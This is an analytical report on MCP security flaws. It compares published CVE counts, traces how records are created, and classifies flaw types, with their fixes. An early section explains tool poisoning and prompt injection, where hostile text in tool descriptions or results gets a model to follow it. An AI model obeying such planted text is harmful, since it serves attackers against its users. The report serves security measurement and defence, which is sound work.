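# Counting and classifying disclosed vulnerabilities in the Model Context Protocol ecosystem

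## The protocol's parts and how a flaw gets a public record

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to call external tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024. It lets an assistant read files on a laptop, query a database or use a web service, without developers having to write a new connection for every pairing of application and tool. Since 2025, researchers and maintainers have published many of the flaws in the code that makes these connections as security advisories and as CVE records, which are public entries that each give one vulnerability a unique number. Several groups have counted and classified these records, but their totals disagree, partly because of how records are created and who fills them in.

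### Host, client, server and SDK

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, names three roles. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs one or more clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The host keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy, while a server should get only the context it needs. In vulnerability tallies, "client" refers more loosely to the whole application.

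Developers can build clients and servers with a software development kit (SDK), a shared library that handles the protocol's messages. A flaw in an SDK can therefore appear in every program that uses it.

Client and server connect in one of two standard ways, which Model Context Protocol (2025) calls transports. With stdio, the client starts the server as a process on the same machine, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, they exchange messages over web requests, and the server can run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet. Developers may also add their own transports. The choice of transport matters for security because a local server usually has access to the user's files and credentials, while an HTTP server may receive requests from people its owner didn't intend to serve.

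The protocol has changed since the first flaws were published. Model Context Protocol (2024) described a "stateful session protocol", in which client and server share an ongoing session. Since July 2026 the protocol has been stateless, and each request carries its own protocol version and list of capabilities. Many of the published flaws concern code from before that change.

### One tool call

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the use of a tool into five steps. Its example is Markdownify, an MCP server with a tool that converts a web page into Markdown, a simple text format.

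1. The server sends the client the name, description and input format of each tool, and the application puts this text into the model's context. The model never sees the code behind the tool. Whoever wrote the server also wrote the description, so a hostile author can hide instructions in it. This is tool poisoning.
2. The user asks for something, here the conversion of a page. The user may be the attacker, or may have pasted in text that an attacker wrote.
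3. The model selects a tool and writes the arguments for it, here a web address. No new text comes in, but hostile text from the earlier steps can shape the arguments.
4. The client passes the arguments to the server, and the server's code acts on them.
5. The client returns the result to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. If the result contains a web page that a stranger wrote, the stranger's text is now in the model's context too.

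Untrusted text can thus reach the model at steps 1, 2 and 5. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows such text as an instruction. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) distinguishes these attacks on the model from the software flaws in its dataset of CVE records. The typical software flaw in a server does its damage at step 4. In Markdownify's flaw, CVE-2025-5276, for example, the server checked only that the web address was not empty, so an attacker could get it to fetch pages from the private network around it. Security researchers call this a taint-style flaw, meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as a network request, a shell command or a file path, without adequate checks.

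An attacker can use prompt injection to supply the dangerous argument that the taint-style flaw lets through, but anyone who can send requests directly to a vulnerable server can skip the first three steps and doesn't need the model. A web page can sometimes send such requests even to a server on the visitor's own machine. He and colleagues describe such a case, CVE-2025-66414, in the official TypeScript SDK. The SDK's HTTP transport lacked protection against DNS rebinding, a trick by which a malicious page gets the browser to send requests to a local program.

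### From private report to public record

Most of the official MCP code, and much of the rest, is on the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone who finds a flaw there usually starts by messaging the maintainers privately. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains that a maintainer can then draft an advisory, which is a notice of the flaw that lists the affected versions and any fixed ones. Maintainers can discuss the flaw privately in the draft and write the fix in a temporary private copy of the repository. They can publish an advisory without a fixed version or without a CVE number.

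Maintainers who want a CVE number request one from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the international CVE Program allows to assign numbers within a certain scope. GitHub is a CNA, and its staff usually review a request within 72 hours. According to GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE*, they check the request against the program's rules and write a short summary of the flaw. If the request passes, GitHub reserves a number, and it publishes the CVE record once the maintainers have made their advisory public.

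GitHub cannot assign CVE numbers to flaws in a project that another CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) covers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most fitting scope, often the company that makes the product, gets the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the number. Once a CNA makes a number public, it must publish the full record within 72 hours.

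One of these rules has a large effect on any count. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get a single number, while products whose programmers made the same mistake separately should each get their own. So one SDK flaw that reaches a thousand servers is one record, but ten servers that each have their own path check with the same mistake should be ten records.

Other databases then copy the record and add to it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attaches a short assessment as an Authorized Data Publisher, the term in the CVE Program's *Terminology* for an organisation that may add to a record after the CNA has published it. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, typically lists a new record within an hour. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, its analysts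 may add tags on the references, a weakness type, a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products.

NIST no longer enriches every CVE record. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that its staff could not clear the backlog, although they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025. Since 15 April 2026, they have prioritized flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software that the US federal government uses, and certain critical software. They also no longer routinely add a second score when the CNA has supplied one. A hobbyist's MCP server will seldom meet those criteria, so the record of a flaw in it often contains only what the CNA entered.

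OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, includes CVE records and reviewed advisories from GitHub's Advisory Database. It links each entry to package versions or commits, which are saved changes to a project's code.

### CVE-2025-53110, field by field

The official filesystem server lets a model read and write files, but only inside directories that the user has allowed. Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found that the server did not enforce this limit. Beber explains in *EscapeRoute* that it checked only whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed one, so a server limited to a folder called "reports" would also open a neighbouring folder called "reports_private". On the same day, Beber found a second flaw, in how the server handled symbolic links. This flaw has its own number, CVE-2025-53109, because the CVE rules require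 separate numbers for flaws that maintainers can fix independently.

The full record for the path check is in GCVE (2025), a database that republishes CVE records with additions from other bodies. The record includes fields for the type of weakness and its severity. The type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weaknesses. CWE-22 is the entry for path traversal, where a program fails to keep file access inside a set directory. The severity field uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

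| Field | Content for CVE-2025-53110 | Who supplied it | May it stay empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Two sentences on the flaw and one on upgrading | GitHub, as CNA | No |
| Affected product | The MCP project's "servers", below 0.6.4 and below 2025.7.01 | GitHub | No, at least one product |
| Fixed versions | 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01, in the description | GitHub | Yes, though the rules recommend them |
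| Type of flaw | CWE-22 | GitHub | Only while the CNA cannot tell; a CWE number is a recommendation |
| Severity | CVSS 7.3, high | GitHub | Yes |
| References | The maintainers' advisory and the fixing commit | GitHub | No, at least one |
| How it was discovered | "UNKNOWN" | GitHub | Yes |
| CISA's assessment | Exploitation none, automatable no, technical impact partial | CISA | Yes |
| NVD's own score and type | None | NIST | Yes |

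The column on empty fields follows the rules in force since 25 August 2026. That version newly allows records to omit the type temporarily, and its rules do not apply to older records. A month later, CISA set out a framework for better CVE data, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*.

GitHub published all of the CNA's fields, but different people supplied the content. The maintainers' notice, GitHub's *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), has the same severity ratings as the CVE record, so the score was theirs. The notice lists "No CWEs" under weaknesses, so the CWE-22 classification most likely came from GitHub's reviewers, working from the report and the code. The maintainers also thank Beber by name in the notice, while the CVE record lists the discovery as unknown. The rules forbid credits in the description and make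 the separate credit fields optional, so a researcher would learn little about who finds MCP flaws from CVE records alone.

NVD added nothing of its own to this record. The record was still awaiting analysis in the version that GCVE holds, from 3 July 2025, and its score and CWE number both list GitHub's address as their source. *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the entry at Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), gives 15 April 2026 as the date of the last change. NIST began moving its older unenriched records into a category called "Not Scheduled" that day, and this record was probably among them. A rating quoted from NVD for this flaw is therefore likely the maintainers' own.

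The records are even less consistent about version numbers. According to the CVE record, version 0.6.3 is vulnerable and 0.6.4 is safe. The maintainers' notice lists 0.6.3 as patched, then advises users to upgrade to 0.6.4. In the newer, date-based numbering, it lists everything below 2025.3.28 as affected and 2025.7.01 as patched, which leaves 2025.3.28 itself neither affected nor fixed. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), which comes from GitHub's reviewed database, closes that gap by marking everything from 2025.1.14 up to 2025.7.1 as affected. But in the old numbering it ends the affected range at 0.6.2, which contradicts the CVE record. Users are safest running 2025.7.1 or later, since all the sources agree on that version.

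OSV has a second entry for the same flaw, *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), which its software generated from the CVE record. This entry marks all code before the fixing commit as affected and lists 13 version labels from the repository. None of the labels is a date-based release, and two belong to releases of Python servers, although the filesystem server runs on Node.js. The two entries list each other as aliases, so a count of OSV entries that ignores aliases would include this flaw twice.

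A number can also exist without a usable record. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, a CVE in the CVE List can be reserved, published or rejected. Reserved numbers have no public details and do not appear in NVD. Rejected numbers, such as duplicates, stay on the list so that people know to ignore them, and a careful count has to exclude them.

### Three dates

Beber reported the flaw privately on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May. GitHub reserved the CVE number on 25 June. The patched version and the maintainers' advisory came out on 1 July. The CVE record followed on 2 July, and NVD listed it about 45 minutes later.

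Of these events, the private report, the fix and the publication matter for measuring how fast maintainers respond. The CVE record gives a date for only one of the three, the publication. It links to the fixing commit but doesn't include the commit's date, and the date of the private report is known only because Beber published a timeline. The record also includes the reservation date, but this shows only that GitHub had set aside a CVE number by then.

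The time to fix depends on the starting point. The patch came 93 days after the private report but on the same day as the advisory, because the maintainers held the advisory back until the patch was ready, as GitHub advises. In a study that measures from the first public report, this flaw will be among the fastest fixes, and the long waits will come from flaws that someone made public before a fix existed.

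The publication date can be 1 July or 2 July, depending on whether one uses the advisory or the CVE record. The year in a CVE number may also differ from the year of publication, because a CNA can reserve a number in one year and publish the record in the next.

A flaw can also remain after its fix date. Markdownify's maintainers responded to CVE-2025-5276 with a filter that rejected private network addresses, but a user soon pointed out that the filter was minimal and had known bypasses. Shi and colleagues write "mitigation" instead of "fix" for this reason.

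## How many flaws have been disclosed, and why the totals disagree

Published counts of MCP flaws for 2025 range from 17 to 315. The most likely figure is close to 100 CVE records, since two counts of that year's records came to 95 and 99. The lowest count missed most of those records, and the highest uses a category that the count's publishers don't define.

### The counts side by side

He and colleagues searched CVE database records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and kept 24. They included flaws in servers, clients, SDKs and larger platforms with MCP built in. Two of the 24 concern Orval, a code generator that can produce MCP code from the description of a web service.

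Shi and colleagues counted only flaws in open-source servers, but they looked in more places. They searched NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 and got 116 records, from which two of the researchers picked out 35 that concerned such servers. They also chose 100 popular MCP server projects on GitHub and searched their advisories and issues (public threads where users report bugs) for words such as "security" and "vulnerability". The 25 advisories they found added no flaws beyond those in the NVD records. Among 147 issues, they found 18 more valid reports, for a total of 53 flaws in 45 servers. A count based on NVD alone would have missed a third of these. More flaws almost certainly appear only in issues, because the researchers searched just 100 popular projects.

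Security companies have produced larger totals. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the Trend Micro brand TrendAI, lists 95 records for 2025 in its "MCP servers" category. They filtered a database of 330,239 CVE records by keyword, then used a language model to check the matches and sort them into eight overlapping AI categories. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a post from the security vendor Helmet, describes a similar result by Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee, who analysed 99 MCP-related CVE records from 2025. The post doesn't explain how Kjoelen selected them, so it's unclear how independent the two counts are.

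Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report 2026* is the outlier. Wallarm sells protection for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. It found 315 "MCP-related" vulnerabilities in 2025, or 14% of the AI vulnerabilities it identified.

| Count | Period | Where they looked | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | January 2025 to February 2026 | CVE database | Servers, clients, SDKs, platforms with MCP | 24 |
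| Shi and colleagues | Up to February 2026 | NVD, plus issues in 100 GitHub projects | Open-source servers | 35 + 18 = 53 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | 48,164 CVE records from that year | Records that a language model classed under "MCP servers" | 95 |
| Kjoelen | 2025 | CVE records | "MCP-related" records | 99 |
| Wallarm | 2025 | 67,058 "security bulletins" | "MCP-related" vulnerabilities | 315 |

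Differences in stated scope can't explain this ranking. Shi and colleagues accepted fewer kinds of software than He and colleagues, over nearly the same period, but ended up with more records.

Scope does matter for borderline products, though. vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records, files a flaw in the trip-planning application TREK under "Model Context Protocol". Such a record might count for He and colleagues as a flaw in a platform with MCP built in. Shi and colleagues might well reject it, because they excluded projects in which MCP was only an auxiliary feature from their 100. Such cases will probably become more common as more ordinary applications add MCP support.

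### From 119 records to 24

He and colleagues list every record they kept by number, so readers can check their filter against those records.

1. The keyword search returned 119 records.
2. The researchers removed duplicates and records marked as reserved or rejected, which left 108.
3. They read each description and kept only those that mentioned MCP in connection with AI. This step removed 72 records and left 36.
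4. They removed 8 records that mentioned MCP only in passing and did not concern a specific MCP component. That left 28.
5. They removed 4 more because the information was incomplete or the flaw unconfirmed, and ended with 24.

Step 3 matters most because "MCP" has many other meanings. He et al. mention false matches from chip packaging, industrial control systems, healthcare and Linux kernel drivers.

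The 24 records still include one Linux kernel bug that has nothing to do with AI models. CVE-2025-68205 affects audio support for Nvidia hardware, in a driver called "nvhdmi-mcp". He et al. classify it as a server flaw of type "Other". It is the only record for which they mark none of their three root causes, which may be a sign that it didn't belong. Excluding it brings the total to 23.

The table also lacks records that clearly belong in it. CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects MCP clients to remote servers. CVE-2025-49596 is in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's debugging tool. He and colleagues knew of both, since they discuss the Inspector flaw in their review of earlier research and their references include a report on the mcp-remote flaw by the security company JFrog. They cross-checked their dataset against JFrog's reports, and they write that they retained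 all known high-severity cases from public advisories. But the missing mcp-remote flaw has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, according to *MCP Security 2026* (2026), a guide for people who run MCP servers.

At least six other records are missing:

- CVE-2025-5276, the Markdownify flaw.
- CVE-2025-53109 and CVE-2025-53110, the two flaws that Beber found in the official filesystem server.
- CVE-2025-54136, in the code editor Cursor. Cursor did not recheck an MCP configuration after the user had approved it once, so an attacker could change it later.
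- CVE-2025-56404, in a server for the MariaDB database, which vuln.today dates to September 2025.
- CVE-2026-2178, in a server for Apple's Xcode programming tools. The listing *r-huijts — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* gives its publication date as 8 February 2026.

Two standard measures, precision and recall, separate the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the kept records that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant records that the researchers kept.

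- Precision = 23 correct records ÷ 24 kept = 96%
- Recall = 23 correct records ÷ (23 + 8 known to be missing) = 74%

The recall figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that nothing else is missing. If TrendAI's count of 95 for 2025 is about right, true recall for that year is only about 17%, since the table has 16 genuine records with 2025 numbers. Almost all of the dataset's entries belong there, so they are more reliable than its total or any percentage that depends on the sample being representative.

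### Why the quality check missed both errors

To test the filter, He and colleagues asked two researchers to review 30 of the excluded records. They report that both reviewers approved all 30 exclusions, but also that the reviewers agreed 96.7% of the time. These results are slightly inconsistent, since 96.7% is 29 out of 30.

The check sampled only excluded records, so it could reveal a genuine flaw that the researchers had excluded, but it couldn't have caught the audio driver, which they had kept. To find it, someone would have had to reread the 24 kept records, which would have been less work than reviewing 30 exclusions.

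The check could have caught the missing records only if the search had returned them. If the mcp-remote and Inspector flaws were both among the 84 records that steps 3 to 5 removed, a random sample of 30 would miss both 41% of the time, so finding no errors would be weak evidence that no records were wrongly removed. But if all eight missing records were among the 84, a random sample of that size would miss every one only about 2% of the time. If the sample was random and the reviewers judged well, at least some of the eight were probably never among the 119 search results.

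A comparison with Shi and colleagues also suggests that He and colleagues lost records early. The two searches returned almost the same number of records, 119 and 116, but Shi and colleagues found 35 server flaws and He and colleagues found only 10 genuine ones. Steps 4 and 5 removed 12 records. If both groups mean roughly the same thing by "server", then at least 13 of the flaws that Shi and colleagues counted must have dropped out at step 3 or earlier, even if all 12 of those records were server flaws.

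Both keyword searches found few records compared with the company counts. After step 3, He and colleagues had 36 records left for 14 months, including clients and SDKs. TrendAI and Kjoelen each found well over twice as many for 2025 alone. The public search tools may have returned only some of the relevant records, or TrendAI's language model may have accepted products that a human reader would have rejected. The eight missing records support the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

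### What Wallarm's 315 might include

Wallarm does not define "MCP-related" for its figure. It also started from a larger pool than the others, with 67,058 "security bulletins" for 2025, 39% more than TrendAI's 48,164 CVE records for that year. Wallarm probably included notices without a CVE number, or counted some flaws more than once because several databases listed them.

Wallarm and TrendAI found nearly the same number of AI vulnerabilities in 2025 (2,185 and 2,130), but Wallarm classified 14% of them as MCP-related and TrendAI about 4%. Most of the gap between their MCP totals therefore seems to come from how each company decides which flaws concern MCP, rather than from how many AI flaws it found.

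Wallarm does describe a classification rule for another dataset, the 245 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The rule combines keywords, product type, weakness types and signs that the flaw can be reached over a network. Wallarm classed 24% of these flaws as AI-related, compared with 3% of its bulletins overall. A difference that large suggests that the rule is broad, although attackers may also favour AI software. If Wallarm used a similar rule for MCP, its total would probably be high.

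Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report Q3 2025* (2025) lists 10 MCP vulnerabilities for the second quarter of 2025 and 37 for the third. These figures include only flaws that also affect APIs, while Wallarm's annual figure of 315 comes from all AI vulnerabilities. If the definitions were the same, the other two quarters would have to supply 268. Wallarm found that 36% of all AI vulnerabilities also involved APIs. If that share held for MCP, about 113 of the 315 would meet the narrower definition, which is close to the other counts of 95 and 99, and the remaining quarters would need only 66. This is guesswork, and Wallarm describes MCP flaws as mostly API problems. In that case the overlap should be well above 36%, and the two reports remain hard to reconcile.

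Wallarm's totals can change a great deal when its method changes. *Wallarm Q2 2025 Report* (Apostol, 2025) reported 639 API vulnerabilities for the second quarter of 2025. Wallarm then replaced its mainly keyword-based method with a more detailed analysis and counted 1,341 for the same quarter.

Wallarm's growth rates need as much caution as its totals because it changed how it counts. It reports that AI vulnerabilities rose 398% from 2024 to 2025, from 439 to 2,185. TrendAI, which applied one method to both years, found a rise of 35%, from 1,583 to 2,130. The two companies' counts nearly match for 2025 but differ by more than a factor of three for 2024, so most of Wallarm's increase probably comes from the change in method.

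### False dates

He and colleagues also plot their 24 records by month, with 14 in January 2025, one in September, two in December and seven in January 2026. The chart seems to show a wave of disclosures when the protocol was two months old.

That wave is an artefact, because the researchers had only a year for 20 of the 24 records and their software turned each bare year into 1 January. They explain this and warn readers not to rely on individual months, but they then call January 2026 the next clear burst "beyond that normalization artifact". That burst is almost entirely artificial too. Only four records have more precise dates, and the three from September and December must be among them, because a bare year always becomes January. So at most one of the 21 January records has a real date, which means that at least six of the seven in January 2026 were placed there by the software.

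The years in the chart may be unreliable. It has 17 records in 2025 and seven in 2026, which exactly matches the years in the CVE numbers, but a CVE number's year need not be the year of publication. Three of the 17 are flaws in the official Git server that became public on 20 January 2026, according to the security company Endor Labs, although their numbers begin with CVE-2025.

TrendAI counts 102 records for MCP servers, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024, which leaves seven without a stated year. Those seven can't be from 2026, because the dataset covers 2018 to 2025 and its yearly AI totals add up to exactly 6,086, the number of records used to calculate each category's share. One can infer that they date from 2018 to 2023, before the protocol existed, and so concern some other "MCP".

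This inference is uncertain. Elsewhere, the report states that MCP servers had no cases in earlier years, and its database query ran on 28 January 2026, so the seven might be records from that month that were included in the total by mistake. If they are old false matches, they amount to little more than one a year. A filter with that error rate would probably have let only a few false records into the 95 for 2025.

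### "30 CVEs in 60 days"

Several posts repeat that researchers filed 30 CVEs against MCP software in 60 days. This is the best-known figure for early 2026, but it has a much weaker basis. *MCP Security 2026*, published in March of that year, dates the filings to January and February and cites NVD and GitHub's advisories as sources. However, the CVE numbers in its timeline all date from 2025, and its entry for those two months describes the discoveries without listing any CVE numbers.

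The figure of 30 CVEs in 60 days seems to have started as a running total. *The Fourth Layer* (kai_security_ai, 2026), dated 24 February 2026, says of an analysis from three weeks earlier that "we had 30 CVEs at the time". That analysis divided the risks into three layers: servers, developer tools and host applications. *30 CVEs and Counting* (Fazulyanov) also lists three layers and gives 30 as the "Total MCP CVEs", again without a time window. *30 CVEs in 60 Days* (AI Agent Digest) includes the time window and also has three layers, but it doesn't list the 30 records. Most likely, someone turned a total since the protocol's launch into a two-month count, and others copied it.

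A real list of 30 CVEs probably existed at some point. *MCP Security 2026* divides its "30+" CVEs into types with shares of 43%, 20%, 13%, 10% and 14%, which correspond to 13, 6, 4, 3 and 4 records out of 30, apart from a little rounding. AI Agent Digest gives the same 43% for the largest group but assigns the 13% to a different type of flaw, the kind of error that happens when people copy numbers without the underlying data.

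TrendAI found 95 records for 2025 alone, so 30 is far too low as a total since launch. TrendAI also forecast 180 to 280 MCP records for 2026, or 30 to 47 every two months, so the slogan may be roughly true as a rate for early 2026, though only by coincidence.

Later versions have the same weakness. In *MCP Security Vulnerabilities in 2026*, Pico (2026) counted more than 40 CVEs between January and April. In August, Forkast's *The Structural Cost of the MCP Security Crisis* still gave "over 40" as the total for the whole ecosystem. Patch Day Alert's *50 CVEs in 18 months is not a growing pain* takes the number in its headline from the Vulnerable MCP Project, a public list of over 50 "known vulnerabilities". A known vulnerability need not have a CVE number, as the 18 reports Shi and colleagues found in GitHub issues show. All these totals are well below TrendAI's figure for 2025, so none can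 be a complete count of the records to date.

### Growth during 2026

Every count with a stated method stops by February 2026. On the hosting site Hugging Face, He and colleagues maintain a larger version of their dataset, but their published analysis covers only the original 24 records. No comparable total exists for late 2026, leaving only partial evidence of the trend.

*modelcontextprotocol — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a listing for the MCP project's own code, had 19 CVE records by April 2026. Some of these cover flaws in the official Java and Go SDKs that became public on 31 March, 2 April and 7 April, too late to be included in any of the counts in the table.

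It is harder to judge whether the year as a whole met TrendAI's forecast of 180 to 280 records. That forecast implies 15 to 23 records a month, an increase of 89% to 195% over 2025. Pico's figure for January to April averages a little over ten a month, which is below the forecast, but it would be an undercount if Pico missed records at anything like the rate that He and colleagues did.

TrendAI made its forecast before a general jump in disclosures. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI then began using their best models to look for flaws in critical software. The research group Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVE records that 21 large organisations reported. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the announcement. Epoch AI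 attributes part of the rise to easier discovery and says more people may also have been looking.

TrendAI's 95 records for 2025 average about eight a month. If MCP disclosures had continued at that pace through May 2026 and then made a similar 3.5-fold jump for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be roughly 234, near the middle of the forecast. But eight a month is probably too low a starting point, because Wallarm's quarterly figures show disclosures rising steeply during 2025. With a higher one, the same jump could take the total past 280.

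MCP records may not have followed the general pattern. The 21 organisations Epoch AI included, among them Microsoft, Google, Amazon and GitHub, have the staff and the model access to search their own code. Epoch AI excluded other reporters to avoid "noisy submissions from less reputable sources". Many MCP servers are hobby projects, and outsiders often report the flaws in them.

Such reports can come in batches. The vulnerability listing site releasealert.dev has a series of entries on small MCP servers, and the entries share much of their wording and their severity scores. According to one entry, a project has not responded to an issue about its command injection flaw. Another describes a flaw in directus-mcp that lets an attacker choose which addresses the server contacts. Because independent mistakes get separate CVE numbers, one researcher running the same check across a few hundred small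 servers could add more records in a month than TrendAI found in all of 2025.

The number of servers has grown as well. He et al. show that the number of MCP projects on GitHub rose rapidly from early 2025 to early 2026, and Forkast put the number of active public servers at about 15,930 in August. More servers and more people checking them would likely produce more records each year, even if the average server had become safer.

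## What kinds of flaw are disclosed

About half of the MCP flaws that researchers have classified let an attacker run commands or code on a victim's machine. Most of the others expose files, give access to private networks or let people use functions without permission. Programmers knew about nearly all of these kinds of mistake long before MCP existed.

Two groups have sorted disclosed flaws by hand. Command injection accounts for 51% of the flaws in Shi and colleagues' dataset and 29% in He and colleagues'. The figures differ partly because He and colleagues labeled some similar flaws "remote code execution", and partly because the two groups found different flaws.

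### How the main types work

In a taint-style flaw, untrusted text enters the program at a source, such as the arguments of a tool call, and reaches a sensitive operation, called the sink. The injection, path and request flaws below differ mainly in the sink, and each sink needs its own check.

In command injection, the sink is the operating system's shell, the program that runs typed commands. Many servers run other programs to do part of their work. If a server inserts an argument into a line of text and passes that line to the shell, punctuation in the argument can end the intended command and start a new one. OSV's *CVE-2025-58358* (2025) describes such a flaw in Markdownify. The fix is to start the other program directly and pass each argument separately, so that no shell interprets the text. Even then, the other program may treat an argument as one of its own options. The official server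 for the version-control program Git had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-68144. He and colleagues count it as command injection, although it is listed as argument injection in their references.

Path traversal lets a request reach files outside the permitted folder. It usually happens because the server checks the path as written, but the operating system resolves it to a different location. CVE-2025-68145, also in the Git server, let a request reach repositories other than the one the user had chosen. To prevent such flaws, a server must resolve the path to the file's final location, following any symbolic links, and then check that it is inside the permitted folder.

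In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker chooses a web address and the server fetches it. The server may be able to reach internal pages that the attacker can't, so the attacker reads them through the server. A sound fix must check the IP address that the host name resolves to, connect only to that address, and repeat the check for every redirect.

Code injection resembles command injection, but the attacker's text ends up in program code. Orval, the code generator with two records in He and colleagues' dataset, copied a summary from the description of a web service into the code it wrote. According to GCVE (2026), an attacker could close the quoted text early and add code after it. Escaping the text fixes this by making the program treat every character as data. A third Orval record in GCVE, CVE-2026-25141, covers an incomplete fix that an attacker could bypass by writing code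 without letters, digits or quotation marks. Versions from 8.0.0 up to but not including 8.2.0 have this flaw, so He and colleagues' advice to run 8.0.2 or later is out of date.

SQL injection is the same mistake with a database query. Developers can prevent it with parameterized queries, which send the values to the database separately from the query.

DNS rebinding exploits the way browsers decide which requests to allow. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain. The attacker then points the domain name to the victim's own machine, and a script on the page sends requests to that name. The browser allows them because the name hasn't changed, and they reach the local MCP server. The server can stop this by checking the Host header, which contains the requested domain name, and rejecting unexpected names.

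Missing authorization means a server acts on a request without checking whether the sender has permission. If the server doesn't check who the sender is either, the CWE term is missing authentication. The fix is to require a login and check permissions before each sensitive action. Shi et al. and He et al. both use the broader label "unauthorized access".

### The two classifications

The table gives both classifications in full. The last column reclassifies five of He and colleagues' records to match the weakness types in the CVE records and omits the Linux audio driver.

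| Type | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues | The same records, re-sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 (51%) | 7 (29%) | 8 (35%) |
| Path traversal | 9 (17%) | 5 (21%) | 5 (22%) |
| Unauthorized access | 6 (11%) | 2 (8%) | 4 (17%) |
| DNS rebinding | 4 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 (9%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 (6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Code injection | 2 (4%) | Not used | 1 (4%) |
| SQL injection | 2 (4%) | 0 | 0 |
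| Remote code execution | Not used | 4 (17%) | Split up |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in a page or app) | 0 | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| ReDoS (crafted text stalls a pattern search) | 0 | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Hard-coded credentials | 0 | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Other | 0 | 1 (4%) | Left out |
| Total | 53 | 24 | 23 |

Shi and colleagues class 43 of their 53 flaws (81%) as taint-style, namely all the command, code and SQL injections, path traversals and request forgeries. The same types make up 14 of the 23 re-sorted records (61%), or 15 counting the cross-site scripting flaw, which is also taint-style.

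He and colleagues also tag each record with one or more root causes. They attribute 18 of the 24 to insufficient input validation, 4 to inadequate access control and 3 to gaps in the protocol. Two records have two tags each, and the audio driver has none. Some of their tags are debatable. For example, they tag a flaw in MCPJam Inspector, a tool for developing MCP servers, only as insufficient input validation, although its CVE record classifies it as missing authentication.

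Their summary of which flaws occur in which kinds of software is less reliable than the labels it is based on. They say that client and SDK flaws tend to involve unauthorized access, hard-coded credentials, DNS rebinding and cross-site scripting. But only four of their 13 client and SDK records are of those types, while eight are command injection or remote code execution.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the flaws by when an attacker can trigger them. 40 work when the application calls a tool, and 13 when the server registers its tools with the client. They take this as evidence of how much the arguments a model writes matter for security. However, some attackers can call the tools directly, so the count of 40 doesn't measure how often an attack has to go through a model.

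### Why one study finds 51% and the other 29%

"Remote code execution" describes what an attacker achieves, and several different weaknesses can lead to it. The four records that He and colleagues give this label have little else in common:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026) covers the flaw in MCPJam Inspector. The program accepted requests from the network by default, and anyone could send one that installed an MCP server and so ran code.
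- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68433* (2025), on the code editor Zed, gives the type as command injection. Zed ran the commands in a project's MCP settings as soon as the user opened the project.
- CIRCL's *CVE-2025-66562 (GCVE-0-2025-66562)* (2025), on the desktop client TUUI, lists both cross-site scripting and code injection. A script in a chart could reach an internal interface that started other programs.
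- GCVE's *GHSA-h526-wf6g-67jv* (2026) covers the second Orval flaw and gives its type as command injection, although the attacker's text ends up in program code.

The same problem affects labels that do name a weakness. In the chat application LibreChat, any logged-in user could run shell commands, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22252 Detail*. He and colleagues classify this flaw as command injection, while the CVE record, MITRE's *LibreChat MCP Stdio Remote Command Execution* (2026), lists it as improper authorization. Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, let strangers run commands in much the same way. He and colleagues classify that flaw as "unauthorized access", which fits the types that GCVE lists.

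The CVE records aren't a perfect standard either. Zed's developers fixed a flaw recorded as command injection by asking whether the user trusts the project, which is a repair for missing permission. Sorting by mechanism and repair would move the Zed flaw to the authorization group and both Orval flaws to code injection, leaving five command injections among the 23 records, or 22%. Therefore 22%, 29% and 35% are all defensible figures for the same dataset, and all are well below 51%.

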